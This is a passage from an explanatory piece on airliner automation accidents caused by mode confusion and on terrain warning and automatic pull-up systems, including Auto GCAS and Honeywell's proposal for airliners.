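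The aircraft settled into a descent of 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain at about 2,620 feet, just under a minute after leaving 5,000 feet. It was flying at about 190 knots, faster than on a normal final approach, on a path about 11 degrees below the horizontal.

The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) concluded that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in vertical speed mode throughout the descent. The commission found three explanations "quite probable". The captain might have forgotten to press the button, pressed an identical one beside the knob, or meant to use vertical speed and entered the digits from the briefing by habit. The commission did not rule out a fault in the panel, affecting either the button or the value sent to the autopilot, but called this "very improbable". The panel in another A320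 did corrupt a selected value in September 1992.

The match between 3.3 degrees and 3,300 feet per minute is strong evidence that the number came from the captain's briefing, but it does not rule out a faulty button. If the crew entered 3.3 correctly and the panel applied it as a vertical speed, the aircraft would have descended in the same way.

These explanations do not account for why neither pilot noticed. The controller's headings had brought the aircraft in to the left of the approach path, and both pilots were concentrating on getting back to it. The co-pilot twice corrected the captain's turn. The vertical speed pointer reached the end of its scale at 2,000 feet per minute and turned amber about 40 seconds before impact. The main flight display did not show the selected descent value. It showed the flight director, a pair of guidance bars that indicate where to steer, but the bars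 stayed centred because the aircraft was following the command it had received.

The captain noticed the speed rising and extended the airbrakes 28 seconds before impact, without asking why the aircraft was accelerating. At nine nautical miles from the beacon, the aircraft was about 500 feet too low, but neither pilot called out the height check required there. Air Inter had chosen not to fit a ground proximity warning system.

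The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. The Commission of Investigation cited research suggesting that pilots need about 800 hours to understand the limits of what they know about such an aircraft. It could not show that the panel's layout had caused the error on this flight. But it found that other A320 crews had made the same type of mistake, mostly in training and sometimes dangerously in service, which was reason enough to change the design.

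### China Airlines 140

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying the approach to Nagoya by hand. At about 1,000 feet, he accidentally pressed the go-around lever on the throttles. The engines gained power and the aircraft levelled off above its glide path. The captain noticed and told him to cancel go-around mode, but one of the crew then engaged the autopilot with the mode still active.

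To get back down to the glide path, the first officer pushed the control wheel forward, which moved the elevator to lower the nose. The autopilot was commanding a climb and responded by tilting the much larger horizontal stabiliser to raise the nose. The two movements partly cancelled out, so there was little sign of how far out of balance the aircraft was becoming. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the stabiliser moved from 5.3 degrees nose-up to its limit of about 12.3 degrees while the first officer kept pushing.

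A push of more than 15 kilograms disconnected this autopilot in most modes, but no amount of force did so in the landing and go-around modes. The pilot's trim switches also had no effect with the autopilot engaged, and the sound that normally warned of stabiliser movement was suppressed. The crew could have seen the trim wheels turning, but the wheels were outside a pilot's forward view and hard to read in a dark cockpit.

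The crew disconnected the autopilot at about 700 feet, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. As the aircraft slowed, its stall protection commanded maximum thrust. The engines are mounted below the wings, so the extra thrust pushed the nose up further. The captain took over, could not get the nose down and tried to go around, adding more power. The aircraft climbed to about 1,730 feet with its nose 53 degrees up, stalled and crashed beside the runway.

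Airbus had already issued a fix in June 1993, after earlier incidents that included one in 1985 and another at Helsinki in 1989. The modification let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet by pushing hard on the control column. Airbus classed the change as recommended, and China Airlines put off installing it until the computers needed other work.

*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, lists 12 causal factors, about half of which concern the aircraft, its manual or the missing modification. This is hard to reconcile with the FAA's statement that the commission "focused primarily on flight crew error". The crew made serious mistakes, but pilots learn in their first lessons to push forward to make an aircraft descend. On this aircraft, pushing forward made the danger worse, much as the 737 MAX's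 trim software later worked against pilots who pulled back.

### American 965

The crew of American Airlines 965 sent their aircraft in the wrong direction. On the night of 20 December 1995, the Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, when the controller offered a more direct approach to the opposite end of the runway. The pilots accepted, which left them little time to prepare. They decided to fly straight to Rozo, a radio beacon near the runway that their chart marked with the letter R.

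One of them entered R in the flight management computer, which listed 12 beacons with that identifier, the nearest first. The pilot selected the first entry, a reasonable choice, but it was Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá 132 miles away. Rozo was not on the list because the database contained it only under its full name.

The autopilot turned the aircraft east and flew towards Romeo for about a minute while the descent continued. The direct route had also removed the intermediate points from the navigation display, so the crew could no longer find Tulua, the beacon where the approach began, which was already behind them. When they realised they were off course, they turned back towards the runway, but a mountain was now in the way. The ground proximity warning sounded 13 seconds before the voice recording ended.

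The crew made a wrong entry rather than a mode error, but the effect was similar because the same letter meant different things on the chart and in the computer. *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (1996), the report by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to plan the approach properly, abandon it, keep track of the terrain and stop using the computer once it began to confuse them. It listed the vanishing route points and inconsistent names only as contributing factors.

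The airline's rules required both pilots to verify a course change before activating it, and either could have spotted the turn on the map. But such a check is weakest when both pilots are busy, which is also when a wrong entry is most likely. In 2000, a US jury divided the fault differently from the investigators, assigning 75 per cent to American Airlines, 17 per cent to Jeppesen, which supplied the navigation data, and 8 per cent to Honeywell, which made the computer.

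### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 was too high on a clear-weather approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying chose a mode called flight level change to descend faster. The altitude set on the panel was higher than the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

In that mode, pulling the levers back put the autothrottle into HOLD, where it stays switched on but leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them. None of the pilots noticed the change. They expected the autothrottle to add power if the aircraft became too slow, as it would have in most other modes.

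According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft had just slowed to its correct approach speed of 137 knots as it passed 500 feet, but the engines were at idle and the speed was still falling. It was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of the 700 needed, and under Asiana's rules the crew should have abandoned the approach. By 90 feet the speed was 110 knots. The crew added power too late, and the tail hit the seawall in front of the runway.

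A habit that some pilots had picked up informally nearly prevented the accident. They switched both pilots' flight directors off and on again, which returned the autothrottle to speed mode if the autopilot was also off. An NTSB presentation shows that the Asiana crew turned off both flight directors, but never had both off at the same time. Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this way of resetting the autothrottle.

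The NTSB found that the crew had mismanaged the descent, unintentionally disabled automatic speed control, failed to monitor the speed, and started the go-around too late. It said the complexity of the automation, and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, contributed to the crash. Asiana accepted that its crew had probably caused the crash by not monitoring the speed, but also blamed the design. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem.

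### Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501

In the other two accidents, the automation disconnected and the pilots had to fly an aircraft with fewer protections. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The flight control computers switched to alternate law, in which they no longer prevent a stall.

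The aircraft would have kept flying if the crew had held its attitude and power roughly constant. But the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit after the aircraft had stalled. The aircraft fell into the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, with its engines working and its nose still up.

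The stall warning became misleading. When the measured airspeed dropped below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning, even though the stall was getting worse. Lowering the nose, which was the correct response, could make the readings valid again and bring the warning back. The flight director also disappeared and reappeared, at times indicating that the nose should go up. At one point the pilot extended the speed brakes, apparently thinking the aircraft was going too fast.

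In its 2012 final report, the BEA attributed the accident to a sequence that began with the blocked probes and continued with inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall. It also criticised the co-pilots' training, because they had never practised manual flight at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

The AirAsia crew started with a less serious fault. On 28 December 2014, a cracked solder joint on an Airbus A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore set off repeated warnings about a device that limits rudder movement. The crew followed the checklist the first three times. After the fourth warning, the flight data matched the effect of pulling the circuit breakers for the two computers involved. The captain had watched an engineer reset them on the ground three days before, but cutting their power in flight disconnected the autopilot and autothrust and put the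 flight controls in alternate law.

The rudder moved about two degrees and the aircraft rolled left. Neither pilot responded for nine seconds, and by then the bank had reached 54 degrees. The first officer then pulled back on the stick, and the aircraft climbed from 32,000 to about 38,000 feet and stalled. The captain said "pull down", an ambiguous order, and the two pilots moved their sticks in opposite directions. Airbus sticks are not mechanically linked, and unless one pilot presses a priority button, the computers add the two inputs, so one pilot's push can cancel the other's pull.

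Indonesia's transport safety committee said the contributing factors included the cracked joint, poor follow-up of 23 earlier faults in the same system, the interruption of power and the crew's handling of the aircraft. The crew had not received upset recovery training on the A320.

Both accidents involved a more basic problem than mode confusion. The pilots lost track of what the aircraft itself was doing after the automation stopped keeping track of it for them, although the displays indicated the change of control law and the instruments showed the height, attitude and rate of descent.

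### When "automation confusion" explains an accident

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a textbook chapter, argues that a mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same action in different modes, so it is not simply a human error or a machine failure. The term "automation confusion" describes only the pilots' state of mind and leaves out the machine's contribution. *Perspectives on Human Error* more broadly criticizes investigations of failures for tending to stop once they find a person close to the event who did something wrong.

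The opposite mistake is to blame the computers for ordinary lapses by the crew. The Asiana pilots did not need to understand HOLD to see that they were 27 knots too slow. The Air Inter crew could have caught almost any error in the descent by making the height check marked on their chart.

Safety specialists use the substitution test to help separate pilot error from poor design. It asks whether other competent pilots would probably have done the same in the same circumstances. For the A300, the test points strongly to poor design, since earlier crews had also pushed against the autopilot and produced the same dangerous trim. Other crews had also made errors similar to the Air Inter crew's with the same panel. The evidence on Air France 447 is more mixed. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise, and none ended in a crash, so the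 crew's response mattered a great deal. The silenced stall warning was still a design flaw, because it could mislead any crew in the same situation.

The investigators' conclusions also depend on the format of their reports. The NTSB names a probable cause and then contributing factors, which tends to put the crew's last actions first and the design further down. The Japanese report lists its 12 factors as a chain or combination, without ranking them. The French commission listed possible reasons why the crew missed the warnings "in no particular order of importance".

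The ranking can affect what gets fixed. In the contributing factor it listed for the Asiana case, the NTSB criticised the documents and training more directly than the autothrottle's logic. But it also recommended that the FAA review how the 777's automation controls airspeed and have experts develop better low-speed warnings. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said that designers had "unwittingly created opportunities for new error types", according to WGBH's *NTSB* (2014).

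After the Air Inter crash, French prosecutors charged a former Airbus chief engineer over the A320's design. FlightGlobal reported that the court acquitted him. By then Airbus had changed the autopilot interface. Such a change can be worth making even when nobody can prove that the old design caused a particular crash.

### Changing displays and mode logic

The most direct remedy is to make the two meanings look different. The French commission recommended an unambiguous display, and Airbus added two zeros, so an A320 panel now shows a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300". The FAA's *Airbus A320-111* records that the main flight display also shows the selected vertical speed or angle, so a pilot can check both the mode and the value there.

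No controlled trial has tested this change, and accident counts cannot isolate its effect because terrain warnings and training improved in the same years. The case for it is that the two modes should be easier to tell apart. On the old display, pilots had to notice a decimal point or read much smaller letters, while the new one shows twice as many digits in one mode as in the other.

After Nagoya, authorities made the A300 autopilot modification mandatory. Unlike a display, the modification removes the conflict even if the crew doesn't understand it. In 2006, the FAA extended the principle to new designs. Its revised autopilot rule requires that overriding the autopilot not create a hazard, and that manufacturers design controls and alerts to minimise confusion about what the system is doing. A 2013 rule required cockpit equipment to help crews detect and manage their own errors.

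The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (2022) also called for a better balance between horizontal and vertical information. The Air Inter crew had a detailed moving map showing their route from above, but no display showing their descent from the side. Many newer airliners have a vertical display that shows the planned path and the terrain beneath it.

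Designers can also search for confusing mode logic before anyone flies with it. In the 1990s, NASA researcher Asaf Degani and his colleagues began representing automation as a set of states and the events that move it from one to another. They could then compare the automation's behaviour with a simpler model of what a pilot would expect. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, later used a program to explore the possible combinations and stop when the two models differed.

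His example came from a NASA simulator study of the McDonnell Douglas MD-88. A crew had told the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off, which armed an altitude capture. The sequence that followed has three steps:

1. As the aircraft nears 5,000 feet, the autopilot enters capture mode and the "armed" setting clears.
2. The captain adjusts the vertical speed during the capture.
3. The autopilot returns to vertical speed mode with no altitude armed, and climbs through 5,000 feet.

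In the pilot's simpler model, a set altitude stays in force until the aircraft reaches it. The program finds the mismatch at step 3 by trying every allowed sequence of events, including ones a test pilot might never think of. Engineers can then change the logic or the display and run the search again.

This method finds real problems, as the MD-88 case shows, but it can only compare the automation with the analysts' model of the pilot, so a pilot who expects something else may still be surprised. It also cannot be used to predict whether a tired pilot will look at a correct display. The method is best for removing bad mode logic early, when changes are cheap, and pilots still need to test the result in a simulator.

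### Call-outs, monitoring and manual flying

Airlines require pilots to announce mode changes aloud, which forces them to look at the new mode. Air Inter already had such a rule, but its crew skipped many of the calls. After the Asiana crash, NTSB (2014) asked the airline to reinforce its procedures for changing automation settings and calling them out. The eye-tracking results suggest that pilots under less pressure also miss mode changes, so call-outs work better as a backup to clear displays than as a replacement for them.

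Training has a similar limit. American Airlines had used an earlier crash in Nepal to teach its pilots the danger of relying on the flight management computer when lost near mountains. The Cali crew had probably taken that course, yet they made much the same mistake. Aeronautica Civil concluded that warning crews was not enough, because pilots who have lost track of their situation may not realize it. The Japanese commission likewise thought that routine training could only partly prepare crews to handle functions they rarely use while under stress, and asked Airbus to review the design with that in mind.

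After its accident, Air Inter took a more practical step and, from April 1992, stopped pairing two pilots new to the A320, generally those with fewer than 300 hours on the type. The rule makes it more likely that one pilot will notice an unusual descent, and it does not depend on the crew recognising its own confusion.

The FAA's main study of the wider problem, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, appeared in September 2013. It updated a 1996 review the agency began after the Nagoya accident. The working group, which included regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots, examined 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 voluntary reports and observations from more than 9,000 flights. The Associated Press reported that, according to a 2011 draft, pilots had trouble flying manually or made mistakes with the automation in more than 60 per cent of the accidents.

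The group found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and were reluctant to intervene, and that mode errors were still common. It recommended more training and practice in manual flying, better monitoring and simpler displays. It also found that pilots regularly corrected equipment faults and other problems before they became dangerous. A sample of accidents contains few of those successes, so the 60 per cent figure describes where crews struggled in flights that went wrong. It does not measure how often automation makes flying less safe.

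In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues used a 747 simulator to test how well 16 airline pilots had kept their manual flying skills. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map and recognising a failed instrument. Air France 447 and American 965 fit this pattern better than the common picture of pilots who have forgotten how to move the controls.

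In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found a larger loss of hand-flying skill when they tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach in simulators. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. The two studies measured different tasks. Both are consistent with the idea that recent practice matters, but neither shows how many hours of practice a pilot needs.

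Practising an emergency in a familiar form may not help pilots much when it comes as a surprise. In another study, published in 2013, Casner's team gave 18 airline pilots a stall and other abnormal events, sometimes as they appeared in routine training and sometimes without warning. The pilots handled the expected versions consistently, but responded to the unexpected ones more slowly and in widely varying ways. A crew's performance in the same announced stall each year is therefore a poor guide to how it will react to an unexpected one in flight.

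Regulators have acted on some of this. In January 2013, the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Since March 2019, it has required American airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and other upsets. In its 2022 advisory circular on flightpath management, the FAA treats manual flying, use of automation and monitoring as parts of the same job, and advises airlines to give pilots regular practice at each.

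There is little evidence that this works in service. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had no adequate process for checking pilots' monitoring and manual flying skills. Without a reliable record of how often airline pilots fly by hand, it is difficult to tell how practice affects accidents. IATA's 2025 figures include no loss-of-control accidents, which is encouraging, but such accidents are now so rare that one year without any could easily be chance.

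## Terrain warnings and automatic pull-up systems

A terrain warning can save a crew that has misread its automation, because it works regardless of why the aircraft is too low. The equipment compares the aircraft's position and path with the terrain and sounds an alarm if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. On an airliner, a pilot then has to fly clear, while some fighters pull up automatically.

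### From the radio altimeter to a terrain map

A series of crashes in the late 1960s led to a study, which found that crews could have avoided most of them if they had been warned of approaching terrain. Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* credits the Canadian engineer Don Bateman with the first ground proximity warning system (GPWS), which used a radio altimeter.

GPWS sounded an alarm if the aircraft's height above the ground directly below it fell too fast, if the aircraft sank after take-off, or if it was low with its wheels up. It could not detect ground ahead. Suppose an aircraft flies level at 150 metres per second (about 290 knots), 300 metres above a plain, towards a 30-degree slope. The altimeter reading doesn't change until the aircraft passes over the foot of the slope, three and a half seconds before impact. GPWS also gave little protection once the crew had extended the wheels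 and flaps, because a descent into a field then produced much the same readings as a landing.

The terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) adds a stored map to the older radio altimeter alarms, which remain as a second layer of warning. IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019) describes Honeywell's version, which uses the aircraft's position, altitude, attitude, ground speed and vertical speed. Its database covers the world's terrain, known obstacles at least 100 feet high, and most runways longer than 3,500 feet.

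Many times a minute, the computer projects the aircraft's path and calculates two envelopes of airspace ahead of it. The crew gets a caution if stored terrain or an obstacle enters the larger envelope, and a warning if it enters the smaller one. According to Honeywell's *MK V & MK VII EGPWS Pilot Guide* (2000), the caution typically comes 60 seconds before the conflict and the warning 30 seconds before. During the warning, a voice repeats "pull up" until the danger has passed. An aircraft flying at 150 metres per second covers 9 kilometres in 60 seconds and 4.5 kilometres in 30.

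Every landing is a descent towards terrain, so the computer has to relax its limits near a runway. It sets a minimum height around each runway in its database, and this minimum increases with distance from the runway. In Honeywell's software since 2003, the minimum can begin a quarter of a nautical mile from the runway and rise by 200 feet per mile over the first mile. The computer issues an alert if an aircraft sinks below the minimum, even with its wheels and flaps down.

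When a warning sounds, the crew should disconnect the autopilot, apply full thrust and raise the nose until the aircraft is close to a stall, then keep climbing until the warning stops and the aircraft is safe. At night or in cloud, IATA wants pilots to react to cautions as well, without first checking whether the alert is real. In clear daylight they may make a smaller correction. Pilots should add a turn to the climb only if they can see the terrain or have good reason to think turning is safer.

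### How far accidents fell

The FAA ordered GPWS for large airliners in 1974, then extended the requirement to smaller jets in 1978 and to turboprops with ten or more seats in 1992. Before 1975, the world's commercial jets had about eight CFIT accidents a year, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria for the Installation Approval of a Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000), which says GPWS reduced that number dramatically. *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems*, a guide from the American business aviation association NBAA, reports a smaller drop, from about 3.5 fatal accidents a year to two. The two counts probably cover different aircraft.

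American 965 had a ground proximity warning system (GPWS), but the warning came too late for the crew to clear the mountain. The crash helped persuade the FAA to issue *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000), a rule requiring TAWS on turbine-powered aeroplanes with six or more passenger seats. The agency relied on two government studies of accidents between 1985 and 1995, which found that the new equipment could have prevented 95 to 100 per cent of them. This estimate counts the crews who would have had enough time to avoid the ground and assumes that they would have done so.

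Airlines' record since then is very good. CAST's *TAWS* (2006), a report to an American government and industry safety group, found no CFIT accident up to then on a US-registered aeroplane with working TAWS. Airbus says the fatal CFIT rate for commercial jets fell by 94 per cent over 20 years. Over the same period, the share of flights with both TAWS and a flight management computer rose from 68 to 99 per cent. Moving maps and satellite navigation also spread in those years, so the fall cannot be credited to the warnings alone. IATA recorded one fatal CFIT accident in 2025, involving a turboprop in the Commonwealth of Independent States.

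Business aviation has done less well with similar equipment. NBAA counts 38 accidents involving business jets and turboprops from 2017 to 2025 that killed 114 people. Richard Meikle, who leads its work on CFIT, called response rates to warnings "generally quite poor".

### Warnings that nobody acted on

Bateman, by then Honeywell's chief engineer for flight safety, discussed three airline accidents of this kind in a talk reported by AeroSafety World (2008). In February 1989, the crew of a Boeing 747 freighter approaching Kuala Lumpur were still setting their radios when the first warning sounded, about 18 seconds before impact. Only the flight engineer realised that something was wrong. At Bahrain in 2000 and Sochi in 2006, the captains of two Airbus A320s abandoned their approaches at night over the sea, then pushed the nose down after an alarm for flying too fast with the flaps extended.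 At Bahrain, neither pilot responded to the "pull up" warning, which sounded for about 11 seconds.

False alarms make pilots more likely to dismiss a real warning. In May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia was heading for Mount Salak in cloud when its terrain warning sounded, 38 seconds before impact. The captain assumed the terrain database was wrong and switched the warning off. All 45 people aboard died.

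That captain's assumption would have been right on many other flights. Honeywell analysed data its equipment recorded on more than 18 million flights between 1997 and 2012. According to IATA, 44 per cent of the terrain alerts occurred because the destination runway was missing from the database, often because the airline had not installed the latest update. Another 13 per cent came from errors in the position the flight management computer calculated. Only about 2 per cent involved a premature descent or an unplanned flight towards terrain or an obstacle.

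Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, reports that pilots in the same recordings most often responded within two seconds, and about as fast to "terrain" as to "pull up". But the analysis timed only the pilots who did respond, and the recording stopped ten seconds after each alert, so it does not contradict NBAA's complaint. Bateman had seen pilots take as long as 30 seconds to act.

### What a delay costs

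A simple calculation shows how much height a delay uses up. In level flight, the wings produce lift equal to the aircraft's weight, a load factor of 1, or 1 g. In a pull-up at load factor *n*, one part of the lift balances the weight and the remaining *n* − 1 bends the path upwards. The aircraft then follows an arc with a radius of V²/(g(n − 1)), where V is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². If it starts in a dive at angle γ, the height it loses before levelling out is approximately:

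height lost = V²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1))

For an aircraft at 150 metres per second in a 10-degree dive, a 2 g pull-up gives:

150² × 0.0152 / (9.81 × 1) ≈ 35 metres

Until the pull-up begins, the same aircraft descends at 150 × sin 10°, or 26 metres per second. In a five-second delay it loses 130 metres of height, almost four times as much as in the pull-up itself.

| Response | Lost before the pull-up | Lost during it | Total |
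|---|---|---|---|
| 5 g at once | 0 m | 9 m | 9 m |
| 2 g at once | 0 m | 35 m | 35 m |
| 2 g after 2 seconds | 52 m | 35 m | 87 m |
| 1.25 g at once | 0 m | 139 m | 139 m |
| 2 g after 5 seconds | 130 m | 35 m | 165 m |

An aircraft loses 78 metres less height if the pilot reacts in two seconds instead of five, but only 17 metres less if the pilot pulls 3 g instead of 2 g. Even a gentle automatic pull-up of 1.25 g, which passengers would feel as a firm push into their seats, loses less height than a strong one that starts five seconds late.

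The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the aircraft reaches its full load factor instantly, keeps its speed and has its wings level, and that the ground below is flat. Over rising ground, the aircraft has to climb, not just level out.

The delay also explains why terrain warning systems produce so many unwanted alerts. The alarm has to sound early enough for a person to hear it, understand it and act. With 30 seconds left, the crew may well be planning to turn or level off, and the computer can't detect that. A system that pulls up by itself can wait until only a few seconds remain, when the crew is much less likely to still be planning a safe manoeuvre.

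### Auto GCAS on fighters

Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force and NASA spent nearly three decades developing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), an automatic pull-up system that the F-16 began flying with in 2014. Fighter pilots dive towards the ground on purpose, get absorbed in a target and can lose consciousness in hard turns. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

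The system keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery at that moment. It compares this path, plus a safety margin, with a stored terrain map. Only when the margin is about to disappear does the system roll the wings level, pull up at 5 g and then return control to the pilot, who can override it throughout.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Preventing a crash comes last because pilots would soon switch off a system that endangered healthy aircraft or interrupted attacks. Auto GCAS should not intervene when its data are too poor to trust, even though that means missing some real emergencies. To avoid impeding pilots, it waits until anyone who intended to recover would already have started.

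In a 45-degree dive at 250 metres per second, an aircraft loses about 470 metres of height during a 5 g pull-up, plus another 177 metres for each second of delay. The system therefore needs accurate position data and a good model of how the aircraft responds. Otherwise, the margins it adds for uncertainty will make it pull up too early.

The US Air Force's Air Combat Command says that tests completed in 2010 included 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If those tests were representative, the failure rate is below about 1 in 560, with 95 per cent confidence. Lockheed Martin, in an undated count, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. One of the pilots was a student who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre. The aircraft had already begun its recovery when the student regained consciousness and pulled harder on the stick.

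Some pilots on the list might have avoided a crash without the system, but an unconscious one almost certainly would not have. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths of this kind. The F-35 began receiving it in 2019, and the programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 crashes over that fleet's life.

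### Why airliners only warn

An airliner cannot perform the fighter's manoeuvre. Certification rules require its structure to withstand 2.5 g, half the 5 g that Auto GCAS uses. On final approach, it flies only about 25 to 30 per cent faster than its stalling speed. Because lift rises with the square of speed, a pull-up can then reach at most about 1.6 or 1.7 g before the wing stalls. An airliner also rolls more slowly than a fighter and cannot sustain as steep a climb. An automatic pull-up would therefore have to start earlier, when the crew may still be planning to level off.

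Richard Anderson, an aerospace engineering professor, argued in AVweb's *Guest Blog* that the F-16's approach would work on modern airliners after some adjustment for their lower roll and climb performance, and that most would need only new software. That may be true of the pull-up itself, but determining when not to pull up is harder.

Much of an airliner's low flying is near airports, where a runway missing from the database or an error in the aircraft's computed position can trigger a false warning during a normal landing. Honeywell has greatly reduced these errors. AeroSafety World gives a rate of 3.1 unwanted alerts per 1,000 flights in 1996 and 0.03 in 2003 for aircraft with satellite navigation and the latest software and database. That is still 30 per million flights, while Bateman wanted an automatic system to activate wrongly on fewer than one flight in a million.

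At the 2025 level of 38.7 million flights, Bateman's limit would allow up to 39 unwanted pull-ups a year. Most would probably only frighten people. But in a year with one fatal CFIT accident, the system would cause more crashes than it could have prevented if more than about 1 in 39 unwanted pull-ups ended in a fatal stall or collision. It might also prevent some accidents in other categories, such as those at Bahrain and Sochi, which would offset some of the harm.

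An automatic pull-up system must also be more reliable than one that only warns the pilots. The FAA allows an airliner's TAWS to fail without any indication about once in 10,000 flight hours, provided that its failure does not degrade any critical system connected to it. Equipment that only lights a lamp and plays a recorded voice can easily meet that condition, but equipment that can move the elevator is itself a critical system, and a false command close to the ground could be catastrophic. Aviation Today reported that Honeywell would have to develop the software for an automatic system to level A, the strictest standard, whereas level C was enough for its warnings. In Flight International, Learmount cited Honeywell's view that a system with full control would need duplicated components and data inputs, probably with voting.

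### Honeywell's proposal

Honeywell began work on automatic avoidance before the attacks of 11 September 2001, because some pilots were slow to react to its warnings. The attacks increased interest in the idea, since the same equipment could keep an airliner away from buildings and restricted airspace. By 2003, the company was flying a prototype called the Auto-Avoid System in a small King Air turboprop.

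Warwick reported that in the early version, the autopilot would steer away if the pilot had not responded within five seconds of a warning. The manoeuvre would be less than 0.2 g, about what passengers feel in a 30-degree banked turn. In the worked example, an aircraft pulling an extra 0.2 g would take 13 seconds to level out and lose 174 metres of height, so a system this gentle has to act early.

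Bateman later described a version that would wait at least six to nine seconds after the "pull up" warning and act only when a collision was seconds away. Honeywell tried automatic recovery on an Airbus A319 near Monterey, California, where a test pilot flew towards a mountain three times and ignored the warnings. In computer re-creations of the crashes at Kuala Lumpur, Bahrain and Sochi, the system also saved the aircraft, acting about four seconds before impact at Bahrain and five at Sochi. These results showed that an airliner can recover late, but not how often the system would intervene on a normal flight, which was the main objection.

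Manufacturers had made that objection soon after the 2001 attacks, when they warned that a fault could make the system take control at a critical moment of a safe flight. Airbus and Boeing worked with Honeywell but did not endorse the system, and both insisted that pilots must keep the final say. John Mazor, a spokesman for the American pilots' union ALPA, said, "We're not thrilled," and objected to a system that crews couldn't turn off. Bateman replied that flight control computers had long kept aircraft within safe limits, and that crews would not notice the new function as long as they flew safely.

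Honeywell's answer was to start with an off switch and remove it only after millions of trouble-free flights. This was a sensible compromise for preventing accidents, because a crew that hasn't noticed a mountain is unlikely to turn the system off. The switch addresses the pilots' objection better than the manufacturers', because a crew may not have time to cancel a false pull-up just before landing. Trimble reported in *Honeywell talking to Airbus and Boeing about fitting device* that existing airliners were unlikely to get the system because development and certification would be too expensive. Honeywell hoped to sell it for the Airbus A350 and Boeing 787, which were then new designs.

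Airliners still rely on the crew to respond to terrain. Honeywell's *Autonomy for Airlines* presents EGPWS as a source of alerts. Manufacturers have, however, automated some related tasks. Airbus autopilots can fly the escape manoeuvre when the collision warning system detects another aircraft. Code7700, an aviation training site, explained in 2021 that Dassault had designed its Falcon 10X business jet to return to straight and level flight at the press of a button. This would help a disoriented pilot, but the pilot has to press the button, and the aircraft could still hit a mountain in level flight.

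### When the automation itself is at fault

Terrain equipment can catch another system's error only if it doesn't share that error. On American 965, the crew had entered the wrong beacon, but the position calculated by the aircraft's computers was still correct. TAWS would have had that position and could have warned the crew much earlier. For the same reason, it can warn a crew when an autopilot misses its altitude or a flight management computer follows a bad route.

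A wrong position is more dangerous because the autopilot and the terrain warning system (TAWS) may both rely on it. The FAA allows an airliner's TAWS to take its horizontal position from the flight management computer. If that position is a few miles off, the autopilot flies the wrong path over the ground while the TAWS checks the wrong part of its map. The TAWS may then sound an alarm over flat land or fail to warn of a ridge ahead. IATA recommends connecting a satellite receiver directly to the TAWS, so that its position doesn't come through the flight management computer. But if both systems depend on satellite signals, an attacker could still mislead both by faking those signals.

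Radio altimeters are another common source of error. A false reading closed the throttles on Turkish Airlines 1951. In Honeywell's data, 57 per cent of "too low" alerts were false, and faulty radio altimeters were the main cause. Newer versions of EGPWS check the radio height against other data before using it.

Better knowledge of the terrain would have changed little in the 737 MAX accidents, because the pilots knew they were descending and were already pulling back on the control column. An automatic pull-up that worked through the elevator would have had to overcome the same mistrimmed stabiliser, and one that worked through the autopilot would have depended on a system that had disconnected. Automatic avoidance can correct a bad instruction from the selector panel or the flight management computer, but not a fault in the computers and actuators that have to carry out the pull-up. To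 overcome such a fault, it would need its own route to the control surfaces and priority over other commands, and these would make a fault in the avoidance system itself very dangerous. Run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor can overrule complex software, has the same problem.

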